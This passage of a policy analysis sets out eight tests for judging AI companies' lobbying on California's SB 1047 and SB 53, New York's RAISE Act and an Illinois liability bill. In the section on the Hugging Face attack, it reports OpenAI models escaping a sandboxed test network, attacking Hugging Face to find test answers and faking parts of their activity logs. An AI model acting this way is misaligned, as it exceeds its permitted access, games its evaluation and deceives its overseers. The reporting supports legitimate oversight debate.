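| 5. Does the company's stance move once legislators meet its request? | It supports the bill, goes neutral or softens its opposition | It raises a new objection to the same clause, though the amendment created no new problem |
| 6. Does it say the same in other venues? | Its letters, agency comments and drafts agree | It backs a duty in one place and tries to remove it in another |
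| 7. Does the rule cost it more than its present practice? | It supports a duty that it doesn't yet meet | It supports only what it already does |
| 8. Did it commit itself while the outcome was open? | It backed a named version before the deciding vote | It praised the law afterwards |

Failing either of the last two tests isn't misconduct. It only means that the company's support reveals little about its motives.

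### Whether the protection survives

To apply the first test, the observer reads the old and new clauses and asks whether the change would require a developer to behave differently. Software that scores similarity is a poor substitute for this reading, as Fan and Yao found with EPA rules.

The most common mistake is to treat every narrower duty as a diluted one. SB 1047 originally required developers to specify their tests before training a model. The August amendments moved the deadline to just before release because, as Calvin explains, developers might not be able to specify the tests so early. Anthropic had made a similar complaint, noting that training can take several months. The later deadline kept most of the protection for the public, who encounter a model only after its release. It gave less protection against a model that becomes dangerous during training, so whether the change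 diluted the duty depends on which risk the duty was meant to reduce.

A company's request for a lighter duty also reveals little about that company, because companies commonly want less oversight. Nearly all the public companies' letters that Du and colleagues studied favored management, compared with 22.9% of those from institutional investors.

If a change does remove protection, the observer should look for a binding replacement. The usual mistake is to count a voluntary program as one, when a company may offer such a program to avoid a binding duty.

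A provision can be equivalent to the one it replaces even if it looks quite different. Anthropic wanted developers to publish redacted safety protocols instead of filing full ones with the proposed state agency. The public would have been able to read the redacted protocols, but the state would have lost automatic access to the full text. According to Calvin, the August amendments addressed most of that loss by giving the attorney general access to the unredacted version on request.

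### Evidence that others can check

A company that calls a duty unworkable should be able to show why. In its July letter, Anthropic asked for 15 days to report incidents instead of 72 hours. It wrote that, in its experience, the shorter deadline was more likely to distract the people responding to an incident than to help. It gave no record of past incidents or how long they took to investigate, so nobody outside the company could check the claim. Anthropic had better support for its argument that safety frameworks were too new for fixed standards. It reported finding many ambiguities in its own framework when first applying it to a product launch, and the framework was public, so readers could at least examine it.

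Tran and colleagues measured how much evidence companies usually provide in comments on federal AI policy. They chose 40 dockets from ten agencies, and each docket had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. Of the 13,698 comments in these dockets, 2,664 remained after the researchers removed those under two pages, copies from letter-writing campaigns and files without usable text. They used a language model to extract the citations and tested its accuracy on about 100 documents that they had marked up by hand.

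A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. Comments of the same length from trade associations, government bodies, civil society groups and universities cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. The table gives each group's citation rate as a multiple of the business rate.

| Who commented | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.40 | 8.16 | No clear difference |
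| Civil society groups | 2.32 | 3.39 | 2.20 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 5.57 | No clear difference |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | No clear difference | 3.33 |
| Individuals | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.48 |

Tran and colleagues conclude that businesses' comments alone give little support to the fear that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. They also think the low counts are inconsistent with the industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking". That is a fair challenge to businesses in general, but the category covers every kind of business that commented, so we can't use it to judge whether a particular AI developer's request was well supported.

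These counts are not a reliable measure of quality. The researchers didn't examine what each citation was for, so a source that proves a comment's main point counts the same as one mentioned in passing. Their largest category, websites, includes both technical reports and company blog posts. The counts also leave out a company's unpublished test results, even if it describes them in detail, though these might be more useful to a regulator than a dozen articles. Tran and colleagues describe a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, who valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

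Commenters can also choose sources that suit them. Over half of the 779 commenters in one part of the analysis cited their own organization's work at least once, and 38 of them made 55% of all self-citations. Those 38 included 13 civil society groups, ten businesses and nine universities, so self-citation isn't limited to businesses.

Peer review doesn't settle the question either. About 42% of citations to research were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, and this share didn't differ reliably between types of commenter. Of the 921 distinct preprints, 401 later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. Tran and colleagues explicitly decline to treat peer review as a stand-in for quality, which seems right because much of the relevant research is only months old.

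For the third test, it is better to find the one factual claim the request depends on and ask how an outsider could discover that it was false. The observer can ignore the length of the reference list.

### Whether anyone can find and punish a breach

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer and future US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railroads' regulator. Olney wrote that the Commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, warn that scholars have made too much of this letter, which shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted. Still, it explains why a company might prefer a weak law to no law, and why the fourth test covers enforcement as well as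 the duty itself.

An observer should ask who would discover a breach before looking at the size of the fine, because a large fine won't deter a company that expects its breaches to stay hidden. In an AI company, that person will often be an employee. SB 1047 protected employees who reported that a model posed an unreasonable risk, even if the company had broken no law. Anthropic wanted to limit this protection to reports of false statements or breaches of the protocol, because it feared that broader wording would lead to leaks of its intellectual property. It added that it didn't intend to limit the protections in California's existing labor law.

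*Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, went through the letter request by request. Its author shared the worry about leaks but thought protecting reports of dangerous models would be valuable in most circumstances. Under Anthropic's wording, an employee who thought the company was faithfully following a bad protocol would have had to rely on other laws for protection, so the state would have been less likely to hear about the failures that a protocol can't catch.

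### How the company behaves

The fifth test is whether a company drops its opposition when legislators make the changes it requested. Doing so gives up something valuable, since opposing a bill seems to be the most effective way to lobby on it. Anthropic had promised to support SB 1047 only if legislators made all its changes. They made only some, but Anthropic passes this test because it still assessed the amended bill favorably in August, which was more than it had promised.

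The trade groups' conduct is easier to mistake for bad faith. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), the August coalition letter that CCIA published, still urged a "no" vote after legislators had addressed some of the groups' complaints. But the groups also said that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill. They hadn't offered to drop their opposition in exchange for anything, so they broke no promise. Their detailed complaints, such as the one about shutdown requirements, were arguments against the bill rather than terms for accepting it.

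The sixth test is needed because a public letter is seldom a company's whole campaign. OpenAI's requests to European officials, for instance, were far more specific than its chief executive's speeches about regulation. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and trade associations divide the work, with the associations supplying more of the legal argument, so an observer should read what both submit.

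A company's statements may differ because they concern different duties, so a difference alone doesn't show hypocrisy. For example, a company can reasonably accept an audit by a qualified private firm and object to one by an agency with no technical staff. If the observer has only public documents, consistent statements may show only that the company is careful about what it publishes.

The seventh test compares the duty with current practice because several of the commercial reasons for supporting a rule disappear when it would cost the company more than it already spends. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already written safety frameworks, so Anthropic's praise for SB 1047's duty to have one is weak evidence that it was willing to sacrifice anything. But this isn't evidence against the duty, since, as Anthropic pointed out, some developers still had no framework and nothing stopped a company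 from misleading the public about the one it had.

The most common misreading of this test is to infer that a rule must be protecting a company because the company can tolerate it. Carpenter and Moss give an example from the regulation of cotton dust in factories. The economist W. Kip Viscusi observed in 1992 that large companies had stopped asking for changes to the rule once they complied with it, and presumed that they now valued it as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rule might have survived because it was popular, or because American institutions make any rule hard to change.

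Finally, the observer should check the date, since almost any company can praise a law once it has passed. Anthropic sent its August letter a week before the floor votes and more than a month before the veto, when the outcome was still open. But the letter was only a partial commitment, because the company said it was "not certain" of its own assessment.

Early praise for a bill's aims doesn't count as support. In its letter opposing SB 1047, OpenAI wrote that it supported the bill's focus on safe development. Early support also counts for less if everyone expects the bill to fail, because the company gets credit for accepting a duty it will probably never have to perform.

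### What it takes to prove capture

An amendment that fails the first four tests is good evidence of dilution. It doesn't prove capture, for which Carpenter and Moss require three things:

- an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be mistaken
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

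They call the fact that an industry benefits from a rule "deeply insufficient" evidence of capture. The regulator may have made a mistake, or the benefit may be a byproduct of a rule that serves the public. They quote the economist Roger Noll's warning that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners is almost certain to find some. In a separate chapter, *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, Carpenter adds that the public and an industry may want the same thing on some points.

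Few cases, if any, clearly meet this standard. Carpenter and Moss think the best American candidate is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the former federal agency that decided which airlines could enter the market, and they have doubts even about that. They accept that such a strict standard may cause researchers to miss real capture, but consider false alarms more common. They also insist that capture comes in degrees. In its weak form, an industry's influence reduces a rule's benefits but leaves the public better off than it would be without the rule. So even a proven case of capture may be a reason to repair a law instead of repealing it.

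Another difficulty, raised in The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, is that there is no accepted standard for how much bias amounts to capture, or whether one slightly weakened rule would count. In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests that researchers could use the statutes Congress has passed as a benchmark for the public interest. This can work for judging an agency that is carrying out a statute, but not legislators who are still writing one. An observer of an AI bill could use the bill's stated purpose instead, but would then have to defend that purpose against people who think the bill is misguided.

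Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* said that legislators had amended SB 1047 following Anthropic's suggestions and that the bill emerged with "a little less teeth". Even if both statements are right, a critic alleging capture would also have to show that the lost enforcement powers served the public and that Anthropic meant to steer the bill away from the public interest.

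### Three requests on SB 1047

Anthropic's request about outside testing meets the criteria for an improvement. The company thought the July text could be read as forbidding outsiders to test a model until someone had already tested it, and legislators added an exemption for evaluation. The change removed no duty from developers, so it needed no replacement, and anyone could confirm the problem by reading the clause. The LessWrong author, who disagreed with several of Anthropic's other requests, had at first overlooked the wording but agreed that it needed clarifying. The change also made dangerous flaws easier to find. The request provides little evidence about Anthropic's motives, because the company gave up nothing by making it.

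OpenAI's request that the state leave frontier models to the federal government fails the test for improvement. Granting it would have removed every safety duty the bill placed on developers. In its letter, OpenAI pointed instead to an executive order, voluntary commitments and three bills in Congress that would have supported the federal AI Safety Institute, given researchers access to computing and expanded AI education. None of these would have required OpenAI to write a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI also predicted that engineers and companies would leave California and cited members of Congress who shared that fear, but gave no data.

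OpenAI had a serious argument. Biological and nuclear risks concern national security, federal agencies know more about them, and states might compete with those agencies for the few available experts. Anthropic partly agreed, writing in August that the federal government might in theory handle such risks best, but it doubted that Congress would act in time. OpenAI failed the second test because it asked California to give up a binding law before a federal replacement existed. It would have passed if it had asked the state to withdraw the law's duties once a federal law imposed similar ones.

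Reasonable readers can differ about Anthropic's central request, which was to limit enforcement before any harm had occurred. Under this proposal, the state couldn't have punished a developer merely for having a poor protocol. Anthropic proposed, as an equivalent, that developers be liable if a poor protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe.

The argument for the request is that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. An agency that guessed wrong could have made every developer adopt the same useless procedure, while liability would have given companies a reason to look for better precautions. Anthropic also argued that people who doubted the danger could more easily accept a law based on liability, because a developer that caused no harm would owe nothing.

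The LessWrong author replied that the request would remove the bill's main means of preventing a catastrophe, and wondered how a court without technical experts would judge a protocol. A commenter on the post explained why liability might fail to deter developers. A developer worth $5 billion can pay for $1 billion of damage, so it has good reason to avoid causing it. If its model contributes to $400 billion of damage, the developer can pay at most 1.25% of the cost before going bankrupt. The commenter noted that nuclear plants pay penalties for unsafe practices even when no accident follows. Another commenter thought compulsory insurance might help if insurers could price the risk accurately.

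Anthropic's August letter mentioned insurance as one possible incentive, so the two sides were closer than they first appear. Their disagreement depends largely on what kind of disaster comes first. If several billion-dollar accidents happen before anything worse, companies will learn from paying for them, and liability could be a fair equivalent. If the first serious accident costs more than any developer could pay, the request fails the second test. The LessWrong author was unsure whether SB 1047 as a whole would do more good than harm, which is another reason not to treat either verdict as obvious.

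### How far evidence should change the observer's mind

Passing a test should raise the observer's confidence in a company by an amount that depends on how often an insincere company would pass it too. Suppose, for this example, that a "sincere" company wants the protection a bill provides, while a "strategic" one supports the bill only for its own advantage. (Vormedal and Meckling use the same two words differently.) The observer starts with even odds and updates them with Bayes' rule:

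odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if sincere ÷ chance if strategic)

All the probabilities in this table are invented.

| What the observer sees | Chance if sincere | Chance if strategic | Belief that the company is sincere, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support after the outcome is clear | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% |
| No support even then | 0.1 | 0.2 | 33% |
| Early support for a costly audit | 0.5 | 0.1 | 83% |
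| No early support for the audit | 0.5 | 0.9 | 36% |

Late support is weak evidence of sincerity, because both kinds of company usually offer it. Early support for the audit multiplies the odds that a company is sincere by five, even though half of the sincere companies don't offer it. On these numbers, refusing to back a bill that has already won is stronger evidence about a company than backing it.

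The conclusion also depends on the observer's initial estimate. Someone who initially saw only a 20% chance that the company was sincere would raise that to 56% after seeing early support for the audit. Two people can therefore agree about what a company did and how strong that evidence is, yet disagree about how likely the company is to be sincere.

Multiplying the odds again for each favorable sign is valid only if the signs are independent, meaning that, among companies of the same kind, one sign doesn't make another more likely. Suppose a company endorses the audit in a committee letter, a press release and a speech. Treating these as three independent signs would multiply the odds by 125 and make the observer over 99% confident. But once the company has written to the committee, it will almost certainly repeat itself in public, whether it is sincere or not. The press release and the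 speech therefore add almost no evidence, and the observer's confidence should stay near 83%.

The eight tests overlap in the same way. The audit example already combines a costly duty with an early commitment, so an observer who has raised the odds for it shouldn't raise them again under the seventh and eighth tests. For each new piece of evidence, the observer should estimate how likely it was given everything already known about the company. If the company accepted a stricter audit after seeing what the first one costs, that decision would count as new evidence.

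## The criteria applied to California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

SB 53, Senator Scott Wiener's successor to SB 1047, began as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July 2025, after the governor's working group published its report, he expanded the bill to make the largest developers disclose their safety practices, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. A week later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. It did so despite renewed objections from tech groups, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025).

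The San Francisco Public Press reported that legislators then weakened the bill on August 29 and again on September 5. The table compares the July text, including the committee's additions, with the September 5 text that became law.

| Obligation | July 2025 | Final text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None | Removed |
| Risk assessments of models used inside the company | Published, with redactions | Confidential summaries for the state | Partly replaced |
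| Reports of stolen or altered model weights | Every case | Only if someone is hurt or killed | Narrowed |
| Reports of lost control over a model | After death, injury or financial damage | After death or injury | Narrowed |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who handle critical risks | Narrowed |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million | Weakened |
| Revenue test for the main duties | $100 million | $500 million | Narrowed |
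| Updating the definitions | The attorney general could change them | A state department can only recommend changes | Weakened |
| Local rules on frontier models | Allowed | Overridden | Removed |
| Deaths or serious injuries that make a risk "catastrophic" | More than 100 | More than 50 | Strengthened |

Removing the audits is the clearest case of dilution. Auditors would have checked whether developers followed their own safety frameworks. Without them, developers only have to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The state also has little power to check for itself. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not let officials see what a company has redacted, according to the Public Press. The best defense of the cut is that the audits were more than four years away, so legislators had time to restore them, but a legal deadline would have given auditors a reason to start preparing.

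The change to internal-use assessments is closer to a fair trade. The public can no longer read them, but the Office of Emergency Services receives a summary every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Some secrecy is easy to justify, since a detailed account of an unreleased model's weaknesses could help an attacker. But outsiders can't tell whether a company's summaries contained any warning of a later accident.

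Whether the override of local rules counts as dilution depends on what cities and counties would have done with their power. A single state law is simpler to follow, and most cities would probably struggle to hire people who could oversee a frontier developer. But cities can no longer fill gaps in the state law.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) said in its September analysis that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", but nobody has said publicly who asked for which cut. Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) reported in August that Wiener was negotiating with tech opponents. His spokesman told the Public Press that the governor's office, tech companies, advocacy groups and academics had taken part in discussions. Wiener said he couldn't recall many details, and the legislature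 withheld his correspondence under an exemption in its open records law.

There is one partial exception. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm whistleblowers could do by revealing trade secrets. Gandhi thought the concern should be taken seriously, so this cut had some support among the bill's backers. He didn't say which companies had raised it.

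### What the companies and trade groups did

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, three days after the final amendments and four days before the Assembly voted, so it passes the test of committing itself while the outcome was open. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) left the company off a list of supporters checked on September 9, but the Assembly committee's list of September 11 included it.

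The endorsement is much weaker evidence that Anthropic would accept a new burden. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that the required testing and disclosure "is something that Anthropic actually already does". In a letter to legislators, the company described the bill as formalizing practices that it and many competitors already followed. Senator Scott Wiener likewise presented SB 53 as a way to write companies' voluntary commitments into law.

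Critics can also point out that Anthropic endorsed the bill only after it no longer required audits. Anthropic spent $200,000 on lobbying to influence the law, according to the San Francisco Public Press (2026), and gave Wiener's office "technical assistance". Its private requests haven't been made public, so we can't say whether it wanted the bill stronger or weaker. Anthropic replied in its letter that without a law, competition could push developers to cut back their safety programs, which is much the same worry that Vipra and Korinek raised. Amodei also told KQED that the bill could go further.

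In August 2025, OpenAI instead asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed the European Union's Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The Code sets out how companies can meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, made the request in a letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. He argued that this would avoid duplication, and that national bodies could run tests involving sensitive information that a state couldn't.

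Critics who annotated the letter replied that signing a code isn't the same as following it, and that California couldn't enforce a promise made to Europe. They added that OpenAI could leave its federal testing agreement at any time. SB 53 also required companies to publish certain safety documents, while the European code required this only where "necessary". The critics are right about the federal agreement, which fails the test for an equivalent because it is voluntary. The code comes closer because European law backs it, but Californians would have depended on European officials to protect them.

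Legislators found a better way to avoid duplication. The final text of SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, if the federal standard addresses catastrophic risk and is at least as strict as SB 53. This gives OpenAI part of what it wanted and keeps the bill's protection, though we don't know whether OpenAI's letter prompted the provision.

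OpenAI is not on the Senate's or the Assembly's list of opponents of SB 53, and Lehane never names the bill in his letter, although news reports often describe the company as an opponent. An observer should record that OpenAI requested an exemption that would have removed most of the bill's force over it, not that it registered a position.

The trade associations did register, with the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet filing as "oppose unless amended". In their joint letter, they thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements" but kept their position. They wanted the bill to cover risky models from small developers, which would have extended the law to more companies. They had good evidence for this request, because the governor's own working group had warned against thresholds based on a developer's size.

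The groups' other requests would have weakened the bill. They wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. They also argued that existing law already protected whistleblowers, but that law mostly covers reports of illegal conduct, and the working group had pointed out that a company can take serious risks without breaking any law. The groups objected to "a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error", although $1 million was the maximum and the amount depended on how serious the violation was. They said companies might not know all the facts within 15 days, but the bill already let them amend a report later.

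The groups' response to the change on internal-use assessments is harder to interpret. After legislators replaced publication with confidential summaries, the groups objected that summaries every three months were unnecessary and that hackers might steal them from the state. The concern about theft is fair, because the amendment created a new collection of sensitive files. But calling the summaries unnecessary suggests that the groups didn't want a duty to disclose the assessments, even confidentially.

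After the legislature had passed SB 53, a Meta spokesman called it "a step in that direction", meaning towards balanced regulation, and said it had areas for improvement, according to TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*. Newsom hadn't yet signed the bill, so the statement carried some risk. But Meta named no duty it supported and didn't ask the governor to sign. Google, a member of CCIA, took no public position of its own.

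### How the RAISE Act moved towards SB 53

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December on condition that legislators revise it. Their 455-line amendment was more than twice as long as the original law and copied large parts of SB 53 almost word for word, according to the Public Press.

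| Obligation | Passed in June 2025 | Agreed in December 2025 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When companies must report an incident | When it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Mostly after harm | Mostly after harm |
| Usual deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
| Releasing an unsafe model | Forbidden in some cases | No ban | No ban |
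| Financial test for coverage | Cost of training | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million |
| Start | March 2026 | January 2027 | January 2026 |

The sponsors kept their 72-hour deadline, but it matters less now that most reports come after someone has been hurt. State Senator Andrew Gounardes had written the original clause on stolen model weights to avoid what he saw as a flaw in California's bill, but the December agreement brought that flaw into New York's law. A thief who controls a model's weights can train away its safeguards, so the theft is a warning of possible harm.

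The Public Press reported in December that OpenAI and the super PAC Leading the Future had lobbied Hochul to align the bill with SB 53. Gounardes later confirmed that her office insisted on California's approach, and said he had felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists. The super PAC was also campaigning against his co-sponsor, Alex Bores. These accounts make industry influence likely, although Hochul may have had her own reasons to prefer a text that another Democratic governor had already signed. Of the 79 letters legislators received about the original bill, 73 supported it, so anyone counting letters would have predicted a different result.

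The first argument for aligning the RAISE Act with SB 53 is that it could help both laws survive. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order in which he attacked the "patchwork" of state AI laws and told the attorney general to challenge them in court. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, suggested that coordination between New York and California could strengthen both laws against a federal override. Alignment also spares companies duplicate paperwork. The longer text that replaced the RAISE Act's June version may have added protections, since the June version lacked SB 53's transparency report for each released model. Gounardes, who had the most reason to be disappointed, said he was "happy where we ended" but planned to return to the issue.

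Critics reply that California could have adopted New York's rule on early reporting instead, which would also have given companies a single standard. Matching the two laws' wording also doesn't protect anyone from a stolen model. By the criteria used here, alignment was a real benefit, but it didn't make up for losing reports that would have reached the state before anyone was hurt. The December agreement diluted the act on incident reporting and penalties. That judgment would be different if Hochul would otherwise have vetoed the act, because the alternative to the weaker law would then have been no law. Nobody outside the negotiations knows whether she would have vetoed it.

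### Compliance, and the attack on Hugging Face

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the first public dispute came within weeks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the bill, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied.

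Disputes like this are hard to settle because the standard is the company's own framework, and if the framework is vague, the company and its critics can each find support in it. An auditor could have given an independent opinion, but even the July text would not have required an audit until 2030. In August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" (Mission Local, 2026).

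By then legislators had a more serious problem, because OpenAI had disclosed in July that several of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, with their usual safety filters off, inside a network with no direct route to the internet. The models found a previously unknown flaw in a service that fetched software, moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, and attacked Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the answers to the test.

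A state official told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, since it hadn't killed or injured anyone. It might have met the threshold in the July 2025 version of the bill, which also covered a loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property". Hugging Face may well have had such losses, but legislators later deleted those words. The July text also covered models that deceived their developer to escape monitoring, and OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The final text counts such deception only if it materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Both versions exclude behavior that a test was designed to elicit, but that exclusion might not have applied, because OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception.

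The original text of New York's RAISE Act fits the attack even better, because it covered models that acted without a user's request and increased the risk of critical harm. If the June version had taken effect in March 2026 as planned, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack to the state within 72 hours. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have applied too, though he wrote that bill and was running for Congress when he said so.

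The reporting duty could have added something even though OpenAI disclosed the attack, because a company that reports voluntarily can choose what to report. Mission Local also describes a September Reuters report that tied OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company hadn't disclosed.

### OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information.

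This is a real new duty, and it addresses a gap the attack exposed. The definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but apparently not a separate case that KQED describes, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The reported request also focuses more on what companies must monitor than on whom they must tell. If a developer needn't report what it finds, the state still depends on the developer to volunteer the information. OpenAI could have addressed this directly by asking legislators to restore near-miss reporting.

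The new duties would be expensive. OpenAI said its own improvements had required "substantial engineering work" and had delayed research (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such costs could form a "moat" around established developers, but that the protections might also be necessary. Since OpenAI was already paying for these safeguards, its request isn't evidence that it would accept a cost it could otherwise avoid. It was in much the same position as the German carmakers that wanted their competitors to fit catalytic converters too.

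There is only weak evidence that OpenAI's earlier opposition was dishonest, even though it reversed its position after an accident. In 2025, Lehane argued about which government should oversee frontier models and didn't deny that they were dangerous. OpenAI still wants a national standard. According to *OpenAI一改此前立场，呼吁加州强化AI安全法案* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, it now supports what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that later become the basis for a federal law. On this reading, OpenAI was following one strategy when it asked New York to copy California and then asked California to raise its standard.

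The reversal counts against the quality of OpenAI's earlier argument. Lehane had proposed that a voluntary federal agreement should be enough, and a year later OpenAI was asking for binding duties because recent events had shown the need for them. The possibility of such an accident was already known in 2025. The working group had warned that advanced systems might get around their developers' oversight, and OpenAI's first security hire, Ariel Herbert-Voss, told KQED that she had worked on this problem at the company. OpenAI may have learned in 2026 how soon it would happen. That is a good reason to change its position, but it also justifies giving less weight to a company's next assurance that voluntary arrangements will be enough.

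The request is weaker evidence about OpenAI's sincerity in 2026, because a company would have made it whether it had changed its mind or only wanted to look responsible after legislators held a hearing about its accident. Support for a duty that OpenAI doesn't already meet would be stronger evidence. In September, OpenAI endorsed four other California bills, including one on independent risk assessments, according to Nair (2026).

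### The actors against the tests

OpenAI has two columns because its requests in 2025 and 2026 went in opposite directions. A dash means that the test doesn't apply.

| Test | Anthropic, 2025 | OpenAI, 2025 | Trade associations, 2025 | Meta, 2025 | OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Keeps the obligation | Unknown; its private requests aren't public | Fail | Mixed: wider coverage, weaker enforcement | Named no obligation | Pass; adds duties |
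| 2. Offers an equivalent | Unknown | Partly for the EU code; fail for voluntary agreements | Fail on whistleblowers | – | – |
| 3. Gives evidence others can check | Partly; cites its published safety documents | Mostly assertion | Pass on developer size; weak on penalties | None | Pass; the attack itself |
| 4. Leaves breaches detectable and punishable | Partly; backed a law with penalties but no audits | Fail | Fail | – | Unclear; monitoring without a clear duty to report |
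| 5. Moves when legislators agree | Endorsed the amended bill, but its terms are unknown | Set no clear terms | Mostly fail; thanked legislators but stayed opposed | – | Too early to tell |
| 6. Says the same elsewhere | No contradiction in the public record | Consistent in seeking one standard | Consistent with its SB 1047 position on developer size | Unclear; praised the law but funds opponents of strict rules | Reversed on binding state duties, consistent on one standard |
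| 7. Accepts a cost beyond current practice | Fail, by its own account | – | – | No evidence | Mostly fail; already adding the safeguards |
| 8. Commits itself early | Pass | – | – | Partly; after the vote, before the signature | Partly; early, but without a named bill |

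## The criteria applied to the state bills of 2026 on liability and outside audits

When every large developer takes the same position on a bill, an observer can't tell whether they share a belief or an interest. A split is more informative because the companies' similarities can't explain it. OpenAI and Anthropic took opposite sides on a liability bill in Illinois and on outside evaluations in Massachusetts, although both train frontier models and, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026), both were preparing to sell shares to the public by September 2026.

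### Illinois's proposed shield from lawsuits

Bill Cunningham, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 3444 in February 2026. OpenAI supported the bill, and PPC Land (2026) noted that this was a change of approach because the company had mostly opposed restrictive bills until then.

A bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would protect developers from liability for "critical harms". These are disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. A disaster counts only if the developer's model helped someone create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

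To qualify, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It must also have published a safety protocol, followed it before releasing the model, and published a report on its risk assessments at the time of release.

These conditions are easy to meet, and no outside auditor would check whether a developer had met them. A developer that was careless but not reckless would keep its protection. The duty to follow the protocol covers only the period before release, so a developer that later abandoned the monitoring it had promised might still be safe from lawsuits. A developer could also skip both documents if it didn't reasonably foresee any material difference from a model it had already evaluated.

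The liability shield also applies only to the worst disasters. If a developer's carelessness seriously injured 60 people, they could still sue, but 600 people injured the same way could not.

One argument for such a bill is that protection from lawsuits gives companies a reason to write and follow safety protocols. That might be a fair exchange in a country with no frontier AI laws. But by 2026 California already required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, so Illinois would have given up a lot for documents that mostly existed already.

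The bill also contained provisions close to what OpenAI had requested from California in 2025. A developer with a similar protocol could qualify for the liability shield by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or by signing a testing agreement with a federal agency. The act would lapse if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements. These provisions fit OpenAI's stated aim of a single standard, but that aim doesn't explain why a company would want the shield, because legislators could accept compliance with European rules without protecting anyone from lawsuits. A more direct explanation is that the shield would remove a very large financial risk.

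Anthropic opposed the bill in April. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its relations with state governments, told Fortune (2026) that it was a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". He exaggerated, since the bill would not have protected reckless developers or covered smaller accidents. Gizmodo, citing Wired, reported that Anthropic was also working privately to change or kill the bill. An observer can't apply the fifth test, which is whether a company's position changes once legislators meet its request, without knowing what changes Anthropic wanted.

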